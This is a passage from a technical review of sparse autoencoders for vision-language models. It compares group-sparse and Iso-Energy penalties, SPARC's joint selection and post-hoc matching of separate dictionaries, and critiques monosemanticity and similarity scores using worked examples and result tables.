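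The same applies to their comparison of sparsity rules. TopK scored 0.2442 within neurons and 0.1373 between them, while an L1 penalty with a weight of 0.0001 scored 0.2142 and 0.1809. L1 gives less control over the number of active neurons and has a known bias. Because it penalises the size of activations, active neurons take smaller values than would be best for reconstruction. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, cite this shrinkage as a problem that TopK avoids.

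VL-SAE's encoder is an especially poor match for L1. Its activations are never negative, so ReLU would not set any of them to zero. Shrinking the weight vectors wouldn't lower the penalty either, because the activations don't depend on their length. Unless Shen and colleagues added a threshold that the paper doesn't mention, the penalty could only fall if the weight vectors turned away from the data, but they are meant to be close to matching images and captions. The result is good evidence for using TopK with this encoder but much weaker evidence about L1 in general, especially as they report only one penalty weight.

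## Training penalties on pairs, and matching separate dictionaries afterwards

VL-SAE's loss does not compare an image's active neurons with its caption's. Several rival methods do, since image-caption pairs indicate which codes should agree. Some penalize differences between the codes of a pair, or select neurons for the pair jointly. Another method trains two separate dictionaries without either constraint and looks for corresponding neurons afterwards.

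### A penalty on neurons that only one input uses

Kaushik and colleagues train one TopK autoencoder on matched pairs and add a group-sparse penalty. If neuron i has activation aᵢ on the image and bᵢ on its caption, the loss is:

loss = ‖x̂ᵥ − xᵥ‖² + ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + λ Σ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

The sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Take a photograph that activates neurons 1 and 2, and three possible codes for its caption:

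| Code | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Caption, same neurons | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Caption, one neuron in common | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Caption, no neurons in common | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.80 |

When the caption uses the same neurons, neuron 1 contributes √(0.64 + 0.64) = 1.13 and neuron 2 contributes √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.85. When the codes have no neurons in common, each square root equals a single activation, and the four activations add up to 2.80. An L1 penalty is 2.80 in all three cases, because it ignores which neurons the activations belong to.

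With TopK, a neuron outside the top k gets no gradient, so the penalty can't activate a neuron for the caption just because it is active for the photograph. The penalty can only weaken neurons that are already active, and it weakens unshared ones faster. Lowering an unshared neuron's activation by 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.01, while lowering one of a shared neuron's two equal activations by the same amount reduces it by about 0.007. Over many training steps, unshared neurons should fall out of the top k more often, which leaves room for shared ones.

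The penalty also falls when all activations shrink, even if the pair shares no neurons. A very high penalty weight can therefore switch neurons off.

The autoencoder uses the same encoder and decoder matrices for both modalities, but it learns a separate offset for each, which it subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. In the toy model of the modality gap, the beach photograph was (1, 0, 1) and its caption (1, 0, −1). Subtracting (0, 0, 1) from the photograph and (0, 0, −1) from the caption turns both into (1, 0, 0), so a single dictionary vector can reconstruct them. This works only to the extent that the gap is a constant shift, and in real models the gap is more complicated.

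Kaushik and colleagues also hide a random set of neurons before TopK makes its selection, using the same set for the image and the caption. Suppose a photograph usually activates a photo-only beach neuron, and its caption a text-only one. When the mask hides the photo-only neuron, the next-best match for the photograph may be the text-only neuron, which training then adapts to both inputs. If the masks differed, a neuron that the pair already shared would sometimes be available to only the image or only the caption. Masking also gives rarely used neurons more chances to reach the top k. With both the penalty and the mask, more neurons fired on both modalities and fewer stayed dead than in a standard autoencoder.

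### Classifying photographs from their sparse codes

Kaushik and colleagues tested the new codes in the same way as the standard autoencoder's, by checking whether cosine similarity alone picked out the right class name for a photograph. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, has 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has 100, and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Codes from CLIP ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
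| Standard TopK autoencoder | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| With penalty and masking | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| Original dense CLIP vectors | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

The full method closes 71% of the gap between the standard autoencoder and dense CLIP on CIFAR-10, 51% on CIFAR-100 and only 18% on ImageNet. The shared neurons represent broad categories such as "dog" or "ship" fairly well, but most of the accuracy lost on finer distinctions is still missing. Classifying with reconstructions decoded from the sparse codes would help show how much of the loss comes from imperfect reconstruction and how much from storing the same concept on different neurons for images and text. If the reconstructions did much better than the codes, the dictionary would have kept the information but split it between those neurons.

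Kaushik and colleagues use these accuracies to measure alignment and don't propose sparse codes as a replacement for CLIP's vectors. The standard autoencoder they compare against has one offset for all inputs, so part of the improvement may come from the separate offsets and not from the penalty.

The same method gave mixed but sometimes stronger results on music when applied to CLAP, a model that matches audio with text. For recognising instruments, the masked codes scored 0.354, slightly above the 0.339 of CLAP's dense vectors. For recognising genres, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.376 to 0.705, close to the dense vectors' 0.710, but adding the mask lowered it to 0.672.

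Neurons in a shared dictionary are also easier to name, because an image-only neuron's vector lies in the image region, where no phrase is very close to it. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, then found the dictionary vectors most similar to the direction it had learned. They named each vector after the closest phrase in CLIP's space. The standard dictionary's leading names included "beautiful blonde", but also "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". Most of the names from the masked group-sparse dictionary referred to blonde women or girls, although "golden retriever" was also on the list. Gender is a known false cue for hair colour in this dataset, so the references to women are informative. This is a single example, and it tests the names at least as much as the neurons.

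### Equal energy in both modalities

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like in the data. They define a neuron's energy as its average squared activation, and their Iso-Energy assumption holds that a concept which both modalities express should have the same energy in each:

average of aᵢ² over images = average of bᵢ² over texts

Like the modality score, this condition can't establish that a neuron has one meaning. The penalty that they use in training is stricter, because it compares the two codes of each matched pair:

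loss = reconstruction loss − β × average of cos(hᵥ, hₜ)

Here hᵥ and hₜ are the codes of an image and its caption. For the photograph in the group-sparse example, the cosine is 1 when the caption activates the same neurons, 0.64 when it shares one and 0 when it shares none. Unlike the group-sparse penalty, this term doesn't fall when all activations shrink, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the codes' lengths.

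Dhimoïla and colleagues add this penalty to an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit, and set its weight, β, to about 0.0001. They tried values from 0.000001 to 0.1 and chose the largest that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05. They warn that the method is sensitive to this choice, because too small a weight has no effect and too large a weight can produce degenerate neurons.

The effect of the penalty varied widely across six contrastive models. In this table, the alignment ratio compares how much shared neurons and single-modality neurons contribute to the agreement between images and captions. A ratio above 1 means shared neurons contribute more.

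| Model | Alignment ratio, no penalty | Alignment ratio, with penalty | Reconstruction error, no penalty | Reconstruction error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.141 | 0.163 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.246 | 0.257 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.244 | 0.253 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

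The ratio rose by more than an order of magnitude only in CLIP ViT-B/32, although the paper describes a rise of that size across models. In the other models, it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. Shared neurons already contributed more without any penalty in four of the six models. CLIP ViT-B/32 also had the largest increase in reconstruction error, about 16%.

With the penalty, most neurons in these dictionaries responded to both modalities and had moderate energy. A few single-modality neurons had very high energy and behaved almost like constants that mark an input as an image or a text. This fits the earlier finding that single-modality neurons hold nearly all the energy, because a handful of strong neurons can have more total energy than thousands of moderate ones. The dictionary vectors formed image-only, text-only and shared clusters. The shared vectors were roughly perpendicular to the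 directions that separate images from text.

When the researchers looked at the samples that activated each neuron most strongly, they found that shared neurons tended to respond to colours, objects and actions. Single-modality neurons often responded to features with no counterpart in the other modality, such as badly cropped images or typical patterns of names in captions.

Removing the single-modality neurons reduced retrieval more with the ordinary dictionary than with the penalised one (by 0.224 versus 0.125 on CLIP ViT-B/32). Single-modality neurons in the ordinary dictionary therefore carried some content common to images and captions, and the penalty moved part of it to shared neurons. On the other five models, the loss was below 0.04 even without the penalty.

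The penalty seems to help most when a concept has the same direction in both modalities. In artificial data of that kind, it raised an autoencoder's accuracy at detecting when each concept was active from 0.29 to 0.52, which is still rather poor. When the directions differed, which *Same Concept, Different Directions* describes as the typical case, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty.

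### Selecting neurons jointly

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, make sharing a rule instead of a preference. Their method gives each type of input its own encoder and decoder, adds up the raw scores from all encoders, and applies TopK once to the totals. Here is an invented pair with k set to 2:

| Neuron | Score on image | Score on caption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
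| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Separate selection would pick neurons A and B for the image, and B and D for the caption. Joint selection picks B and C for both. Each input keeps its own activations, so C could be much stronger on the image than on the caption. Negative scores become zero after selection, so a neuron with a very high score on one input and a negative score on the other would still be active on only one.

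Joint selection doesn't ensure that a neuron means the same thing for both inputs. SPARC therefore also trains each code to reconstruct the other input:

loss = Σ error(xₛ, Dₛ(hₛ)) + λ Σ error(xₜ, Dₜ(hₛ))

The first sum is ordinary reconstruction for every input type s. The second runs over all pairs of different types, so the image decoder has to predict the image's representation from the caption's code, and the text decoder has to do the reverse. A neuron that stood for beaches in photographs and tax returns in captions would make those predictions worse. The image decoder can't predict details that the caption omits, so the cross-reconstruction error never reaches zero, and training favours content that both inputs express.

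Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested this on Open Images, a large set of labelled photographs, with three inputs: CLIP's representations of the images, CLIP's representations of the captions, and representations of the same images from DINO, a model trained without text. For each neuron and input type, they counted how often each label appeared among the 50 images with the highest activations. They then measured how much these counts overlapped between input types, where 1 means the counts were identical.

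| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | Neurons active for all three inputs | Overlap of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 85.7% | 0.17 |

The first and last rows have almost the same share of neurons active for all three inputs, but very different overlaps. Counting the neurons that fire on both images and captions is therefore a poor way to tell whether they fire on the same things.

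However, joint selection itself accounts for part of the high overlap. It makes a neuron active on essentially the same test samples for every input type, on average less than 1% of the test set, and the lists of top images all come from this small pool. If a neuron fired on exactly 50 samples, its lists would be identical whatever it represented. The increase from 0.73 to 0.80 is better evidence that cross-reconstruction brings meanings together, because both of those versions use joint selection.

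Joint selection makes each input harder to reconstruct from its own code, but easier to predict from the code of its paired image or caption. For CLIP, the share of variance explained when reconstructing an input from its own code fell from 0.874 to 0.725 for captions and from 0.732 to 0.663 for images. Predicting images from caption codes improved from 0.234 to 0.513, and predicting captions from image codes improved from 0.340 to 0.526. Adding cross-reconstruction to joint selection made single neurons worse at predicting image labels from captions, raising the average loss from 0.494 to 0.565. Random guessing gives a loss of about 0.693.

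Joint selection needs both members of a pair, which limits its use in search. Someone looking for the image that fits a caption would have to either select neurons from the caption alone, which is not how the autoencoder was trained, or repeat the selection with every candidate image.

### Structure within an image, and other ways to align codes

The group-sparse formula can also link inputs within one modality. S2AE, a method by Liao and colleagues, applies it to patches of the same image region. It forms these regions by grouping patches that are close together and linked by the model's attention. A group-sparsity term encourages a neuron to cover a whole region, and an exclusive-sparsity term encourages different regions to use different neurons. The second term would penalize a "bench" neuron that also fires on patches of grass.

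S2AE places no penalty on captions, but it uses one dictionary for image patches and text tokens, so cleaner visual neurons could still match text better. At one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the proportion of neurons with consistent descriptions in both modalities rose by 4.3%. This small, indirect gain suggests that some apparent disagreement between images and captions comes from neurons that mix several objects in an image.

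SAVERA aligns whole pairs and also aligns each neuron's profile on images with its profile on text. Sparse CLIP needs no autoencoder, so it has no reconstruction quality to lose, but its dictionary describes the newly trained model and can't explain an existing one such as LLaVA.

### What it costs to merge two directions

*Same Concept, Different Directions* argues that alignment penalties improve agreement but worsen reconstruction, because a merged neuron's direction is a compromise between two directions. The paper proves this for a simplified autoencoder with a single concept, one active neuron per input, and the same unit-length vector for encoding and decoding.

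Suppose the image direction is (1, 0), the text direction is (0.5, 0.866) and the concept always has strength 1. The inner product of the two directions is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The autoencoder has two sensible ways to represent the concept:

- With separate neurons, each vector matches its own direction, and the reconstruction error is zero.
- With a merged neuron, the best vector lies halfway between the directions, at (0.866, 0.5). Its activation is 0.866 on both inputs, and it leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 on each.

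It can also leave both inputs without an active neuron, which gives an error of 1 on each. Adding the group-sparse penalty produces these totals:

separate: 0 + λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

merged: 0.5 + λ√(0.75 + 0.75) = 0.5 + 1.225λ

inactive: 2

| Weight λ | Separate | Merged | Inactive | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 | Separate |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2.00 | Merged |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.34 | 2.00 | Inactive |

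The separate and merged totals are equal at λ = 0.5/0.775, or 0.645. Above that weight, merging gives the lower total. Above 1.22, any activity adds more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error, so the best solution is to switch the concept off.

For the Iso-Energy penalty, the paper subtracts the inner product of the two codes, multiplied by the weight λ, from the total. Separate neurons have an inner product of 0, so their total stays at 0. The merged neuron's inner product is 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75, so its total is 0.5 − 0.75λ, which falls below 0 when λ exceeds 0.667. Activity can lower the total under this penalty but not raise it, so the concept never switches off.

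In general, for directions with inner product ρ and a concept of strength 1, merging starts at these weights:

group-sparse: (1 − ρ) / (2 − √(1 + ρ))

Iso-Energy: 2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Both thresholds fall towards zero as the directions get closer, and at ρ = 0.9 they are 0.16 and 0.11. A single penalty weight therefore works like a limit on the angle between two directions, so it will merge some concepts and leave others split.

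Dhimoïla and colleagues scale the codes to length 1 before comparing them, so the result for Iso-Energy doesn't quite describe their method. With that scaling, the merged neuron's codes have an inner product of 1 instead of 0.75, and the same calculation puts the threshold at 0.5.

Both thresholds are thousands of times higher than the actual weight of about 0.0001. At that weight, the simplified model would merge only directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Implementations may scale the reconstruction error differently, but averaging it over 512 dimensions would only lower the cutoff to about 0.95. The two baseball neurons have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so they would remain separate either way.

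So the proposition describes a real harm from strong penalties, but Dhimoïla and colleagues mostly use weaker ones. Their small penalty probably chooses among dictionaries that reconstruct the data almost equally well. Such dictionaries can exist because real inputs contain several concepts at once, which the proof does not consider. On this reading, the method should do little harm, but it should also fail to merge directions that are far apart.

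*Same Concept, Different Directions* also tested the trade-off on artificial data in which the two directions of each shared concept were a cosine distance of 0.5 apart. Raising the weight of the Iso-Energy penalty improved the agreement between codes but made the recovered directions less accurate. Raising the weight of the group-sparse penalty eventually worsened both agreement and accuracy, as expected from the collapse in the proof.

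### Training separately and matching afterwards

The alternative in *Same Concept, Different Directions* is to train separate image and caption autoencoders, as it did to measure directions, and to match their neurons afterwards:

1. Calculate the Pearson correlation between each image neuron and each text neuron across the training pairs.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.
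3. Renumber the text neurons so that matched neurons have the same position.

The second step uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955 for assignment problems. It is needed because taking the strongest correlations first can give a poor overall result. Here are four invented correlations:

| | Text neuron for "beach" | Text neuron for "sand" |
|---|---|---|
| Image neuron for beaches | 0.8 | 0.7 |
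| Image neuron for sunbathers | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Matching the two beach neurons first gives 0.8, but it leaves sunbathers matched with "sand" at 0.1, for a total of 0.9. The opposite matching gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the Hungarian algorithm selects it for its higher total. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change any dictionary vector, so it doesn't affect reconstruction.

The matching with the highest total may separate the two neurons that agree best. In this example, it pairs the text neuron for "beach" with the image neuron for sunbathers. A one-to-one matching also cannot represent cases like CLIP's single text neuron for bananas, which corresponded to several image neurons. An image neuron for badly cropped photographs still gets a partner if a text neuron is free, even though no caption concept corresponds to bad cropping. Readers of the dictionary would need to see each match's correlation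 to know which entries to trust.

Separate autoencoders also use two neurons for every shared concept, which is wasteful if the directions are the same. On the artificial data, a shared autoencoder with the same total number of parameters reconstructed better when the directions were the same, while separate ones did better when the directions were close but not identical.

### How the methods compare

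*Same Concept, Different Directions* compared the approaches on CLIP ViT-B/32, using autoencoders trained on CC3M with 32 active neurons per input. All versions had the same total number of parameters, so each separate autoencoder had half as many neurons as the shared one. To test retrieval, the researchers ranked COCO captions by the cosine similarity of their codes to an image's code. Recall@1 is the percentage of images for which a correct caption ranked first, and Recall@10 is the percentage for which one ranked in the top ten. The figures are averages over three runs.

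| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Image-to-text Recall@10 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| With Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 26.6 |
| Separate, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

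Without matching, the separate autoencoders' ImageNet accuracy is 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Renumbering the text neurons raises it to 25.1% without changing any dictionary vectors, so the correlations must identify many useful correspondences.

Matching is clearly better at retrieval. From images to captions, its Recall@1 was 16.0, against 7.1 for the group-sparse penalty, and runs varied by at most 0.5 points for either method. From captions to images, it scored 11.4 against 4.3. On ImageNet, the group-sparse penalty was slightly better, at 26.6% against 25.1%. One possible reason for the difference between the tasks is that a class name usually involves one main concept, while choosing among thousands of everyday captions depends on several details at once. A penalty that suppresses unshared activity could preserve the main object and lose the details. The paper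 does not test this explanation.

The results also fit the analysis of the penalties. The group-sparse penalty raised reconstruction error by about 17% and improved scores on both tasks. The Iso-Energy penalty hardly changed the error, and its scores were slightly lower than those of the shared autoencoder. That decline may be noise, because its Recall@1 varied by 1.9 points between runs.

The comparison did not test either penalty quite as its inventors use it. It describes the group-sparse baseline as a shared autoencoder with an added loss and does not mention random masking, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. If masking helped as much here, the baseline's lead over matching on ImageNet would grow, but a similar gain in retrieval would still leave it far behind. The comparison added the Iso-Energy penalty to a TopK autoencoder, whereas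 Dhimoïla and colleagues combine it with matching pursuit, which by itself produces more shared neurons. The penalty's poor results are therefore weak evidence against their full method.

The comparison helps with the question about offsets. In this comparison, the group-sparse penalty raised a shared autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from 15.7% to 26.6%, so the penalty itself probably accounts for much of the improvement that Kaushik and colleagues found. Absolute accuracies can't be compared directly between the two papers because the papers used different versions of CLIP.

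Matching kept its lead in retrieval when the number of active neurons changed. With 16 active neurons, it more than doubled the best rival's Recall@1 in both directions. With 64, the gap narrowed, partly because matching's own score fell from its peak at 32. The main comparison gives no retrieval score for the original CLIP vectors, so it doesn't show how much of CLIP's retrieval ability the sparse codes keep. The loss in classification is clearly large, since the dense vectors of the somewhat stronger ViT-B/16 scored well over twice the best sparse-code result here.

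Retrieval can also be good when dictionary entries are wrong. If photographs of waves nearly always come with captions about surfers, matching a "waves" image neuron to a "surfer" text neuron would help find the right caption. But the entry's top images would show waves and its top captions would be about surfers, so it would not describe one concept. Good retrieval scores show that matched neurons carry related information, but checking whether each pair has a single meaning requires examining the neurons themselves.

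### Where VL-SAE fits

VL-SAE lies between the shared and the separate designs:

| Method | Encoder weights | Dictionary vectors | Use of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sparse | Shared | Shared | Penalty and shared mask |
| Iso-Energy | Shared | Shared | Penalty |
| SPARC | Separate | Separate | Joint selection and cross-reconstruction |
| Matching afterwards | Separate | Separate | Correlations after training |
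| VL-SAE | Shared | Separate | None in its own loss (LLaVA's auxiliary autoencoder uses them) |

The propositions about merging don't apply directly to VL-SAE because it has separate decoders. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), an encoder weight halfway between them gives an activation of 1.48 on both inputs. The two decoders can then avoid the error of 0.25 that the merged neuron left on each input.

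The difficulty moves to the encoder, where the halfway weight is 30 degrees from both directions. Any unrelated input less than 30 degrees from that weight would activate the neuron more strongly than a perfect example of the concept. A separate image neuron could avoid this by pointing at the image direction. VL-SAE should have the most trouble telling concepts apart in regions of the space where many concepts have similar directions.

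The published numbers don't show whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages. The main comparisons by Kaushik and colleagues and in *Same Concept, Different Directions* don't include VL-SAE. Shen and colleagues compared it with standard shared and separate autoencoders, but used different scores and versions of CLIP.

A fair comparison would have to use the same CLIP model, total number of parameters and number of active neurons. The number of active neurons matters a good deal because VL-SAE normally keeps 256 active, while the others in these experiments keep 32. VL-SAE's codes would also behave differently in retrieval. If its active neurons all have activations of similar size, as the distance formula suggests, the cosine similarity between two codes is close to the fraction of active neurons they share. Ranking captions by that similarity would then amount to counting shared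 neurons, so retrieval would directly measure how often VL-SAE activates the same neurons for an image and its caption.

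## Scores for the quality of a dictionary entry

Retrieval tests whole codes, so a dictionary can do well even if many of its entries are muddled. Researchers score individual entries by passing the samples that activate a neuron to a second trained model, the judging encoder, and treating the cosine similarity of its vectors as a measure of shared meaning. Three papers do this in different ways, and a neuron can get a perfect score from one method and a poor score from another.

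### Averaging the samples first

Within-neuron and between-neuron similarity, the two scores in the VL-SAE ablations, compare averages. For each neuron i, Shen and colleagues average the OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 vectors of its top images into v̄ᵢ and those of its top captions into t̄ᵢ, then calculate:

within-neuron similarity = average over all i of cos(v̄ᵢ, t̄ᵢ)

between-neuron similarity = average over all i ≠ j of cos(v̄ᵢ, t̄ⱼ)

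The paper calls these Intra-Similarity and Inter-Similarity. Comparing them shows whether a neuron's images, taken as a group, resemble its own captions more than other neurons' captions. The main results are averages over five random draws of 100 neurons.

Shen and colleagues interpret low between-neuron similarity as a sign that the dictionary covers diverse concepts, but an average over so many pairs can hide duplicates. Suppose half of a dictionary of 8,192 neurons exactly copied the other half, so that each neuron had one duplicate among the 8,191 others. If captions scored 0.21 for a duplicate and 0.11 for an unrelated neuron, the duplicates would raise the between-neuron similarity by only about 0.00001.

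*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* looks for duplicates more directly, by comparing the 16 top images of every neuron with those of every other neuron. In one dictionary, about 16,000 of 75 million pairs of neurons shared any image, and the shared images made up more than half of the two neurons' combined set in only 20 pairs. This check finds near-exact copies but can miss looser duplicates. The images came from ImageNet's training set, which has over a million photographs, so two neurons that respond to beaches could easily have different top 16 images.

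### Comparing samples one pair at a time

The monosemanticity score, from the same paper, compares each image with every other image and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly:

MS = Σ ãₙãₘ cos(xₙ, xₘ) / Σ ãₙãₘ

Here xₙ is the judging encoder's vector for image n, and ãₙ is the neuron's activation on that image, rescaled so that its lowest value in the test set is 0 and its highest is 1. Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The score measures how much the images that activate a neuron resemble one another.

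For example, two parrots might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a ruler. If a neuron's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0.1 on the ruler, the three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is 0.75. If its activation on the ruler rises to 0.8, the score falls to 0.39.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. With that divisor, a neuron could score 1.00 only if every image in the test set activated it fully and all the images were alike. The paper reports several scores of 1.00, so they presumably come from the weighted average that its text describes.

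Kaushik and colleagues extend the idea to two modalities with their multimodal monosemanticity score. If a neuron has activation aᵢ on image i and bⱼ on caption j, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two under the judging encoder, then:

MMS(image, text) = Σ aᵢbⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢbⱼ

The sums run over every combination of an active image and an active caption, matched or not. This score measures how closely a neuron's images resemble its captions when compared one by one. A neuron that fires for only one modality scores 0. The score also has image-image and text-text versions, but the printed formula would make both zero for every neuron, probably because of a mistake in a factor meant to stop a sample from being compared with itself.

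Because its weights add up to 1, the score does not depend on how often a neuron coactivates. A neuron that fires on one image and one fitting caption can score as high as one that fires on thousands of each. Kaushik and colleagues nevertheless describe the score as measuring how often a neuron coactivates for similar inputs.

On CC3M, their group-sparse autoencoders had many more high-scoring neurons than the standard one, and masking increased the number further. These results appear as curves without exact values. On COCO, the improvement was clearest in the text-text and image-text versions. The curves include dead neurons, which score 0, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer dead neurons.

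### A neuron for dogs and invoices

Suppose half of a neuron's images show dogs and half show invoices, and its captions are split the same way. All of these images and captions activate the neuron equally. The judging encoder represents every image or caption about dogs as (1, 0) and every one about invoices as (0, 1), with no modality gap.

The average image and the average caption are both (0.5, 0.5), so the within-neuron similarity is 1.0, the same as for a neuron that fires only on dogs. The multimodal score compares the samples before averaging. Half of the image-caption pairs match and have a cosine of 1. The other half combine a dog with an invoice and have a cosine of 0, so the score is 0.5. The image-only monosemanticity score is also close to 0.5 for a large set of images. For 16 images it is 7/15, or 0.47, because each image has seven others with the same subject and eight with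 the other subject.

The two methods are closely related. If all the vectors have length 1, the average of all the image-caption cosines equals the dot product of the two averages:

average of cos(vᵢ, tⱼ) = v̄ · t̄ = ‖v̄‖ × ‖t̄‖ × cos(v̄, t̄)

Within-neuron similarity keeps only the last factor, the cosine between the averages, and drops their lengths, which show how scattered the samples are. Identical unit vectors have an average of length 1, while the average of the dog and invoice vectors has a length of 0.707. Multiplying the two lengths, 0.707 each, by the cosine of 1.0 gives the pairwise score of 0.5. If Shen and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 and reported the dot product of the averages instead of their cosine, their score would detect the mixture without extra computation.

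Between-neuron similarity doesn't reliably fill this gap. It would reveal a problem if two neurons both mixed dogs and invoices, because their similarity would be 1.0. But if one neuron mixes dogs with invoices, another mixes beaches with pianos, and all four subjects are perpendicular, within-neuron similarity is 1.0 and between-neuron similarity is 0. These are the best possible scores, even though the dictionary has no monosemantic neurons.

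A modality gap in the judging encoder changes the result. In the earlier toy model, a third number encodes the modality, so a dog photograph is (1, 0, 1) and its caption is (1, 0, −1). A neuron for dogs alone has a within-neuron similarity of 0. For the mixed neuron, the averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, −1), and their cosine is −0.33. The mixed neuron scores lower because averaging shrinks the content components but leaves the modality component intact. The scores that Shen and colleagues report may therefore fall somewhat when a neuron mixes concepts, by an amount that depends on the size of the encoder's modality gap.

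A multimodal score of 0.5 also doesn't tell us what is wrong with a neuron. The next table uses the same judge without a gap and large sets of samples:

| Images | Captions | Image-image | Text-text | Image-text | Within-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dogs and invoices | Dogs and invoices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Dogs | Dogs and invoices | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
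| Dogs | Invoices | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The image-text score alone can't distinguish the second neuron from the third. All three versions of the multimodal score are needed to tell whether a neuron mixes subjects in its images, captions, or both. The last neuron is perfectly monosemantic within each modality but stands for one concept in images and another in captions.

### Broad concepts and sparse neurons

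Pairwise scores are higher for narrow concepts. A neuron that fires on all animals represents a single concept, but its images of eagles, beetles and whales don't look much alike, so it scores lower than a neuron for koalas. The "Britain" unit from Sparse CLIP, which responds to British currency, buildings and food, would probably score poorly even if readers accept Britain as one concept.

An experiment with iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, supports this. The researchers trained a nested autoencoder, in which small groups of neurons have to reconstruct the input without the neurons that larger groups add. For each neuron, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured how far down the tree of life each pair of species still shared a branch. The average depth was 3.33 in the first group of neurons and 4.06 in the last, though it did not rise at every step. The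 average monosemanticity score rose from 0.06 to 0.24. The later neurons were more specific and scored higher, but a low score in the first group may only mean that a neuron stands for a whole class of animals.

The score also depends on how many inputs activate a neuron. CLIP's original neurons have dense activations, so after rescaling, nearly every image has a weight well above zero. If a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 dog photographs and 0.5 on 49,950 other images, pairs of dog photographs account for about four millionths of the total weight. The score is then almost exactly the average similarity of the whole test set, even though the neuron's top 50 images all show dogs.

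This may explain why the original neurons all have nearly the same score. In CLIP's last layer, their scores average 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Sparse neurons are not averaged over the whole test set in this way, and many score far higher. This is a real improvement in that a sparse neuron has fewer unrelated activations to explain, but it doesn't show that the top images of the original neurons lacked a common subject.

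Very sparse neurons have the opposite problem, because their scores depend on very few images. If a neuron fires on only two images, its score is their cosine similarity, which can be close to 1 for near-duplicates and below 0 for a dissimilar pair. In an autoencoder eight times wider than CLIP's last layer, the best and worst neurons scored 0.81 and −0.01. At 64 times the width, they scored 1.00 and −0.10. Scores based on a handful of images would widen the range at both ends in this way, so each score should be reported with the number of images that activate the neuron.

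A dictionary can also get a higher average score by leaving out much of what the representation contains. In one set of autoencoders for CLIP's last layer, the one that kept 50 active neurons per image had an average monosemanticity score of 0.07, and its reconstruction explained 74.9% of the variance. With 20 active neurons, the score was 0.16 and the explained variance 66.8%. With a single active neuron, the score rose to 0.37, but the explained variance fell to 31.3%.

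### How much depends on the judge

The same neurons can have very different scores under different judging encoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* mainly uses DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and repeats its measurements with a CLIP model:

| Neurons, last layer of CLIP ViT-L | Average score, DINOv2 as judge | Average score, CLIP ViT-B as judge |
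|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.0135 | 0.4812 |
| Sparse autoencoder, four times as wide | 0.19 | 0.61 |

CLIP ViT-B gives unrelated images a similarity of nearly 0.5, so a score of 0.5 is excellent with DINOv2 but close to the baseline with CLIP. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same encoder. The autoencoder's neurons score as more monosemantic with both encoders.

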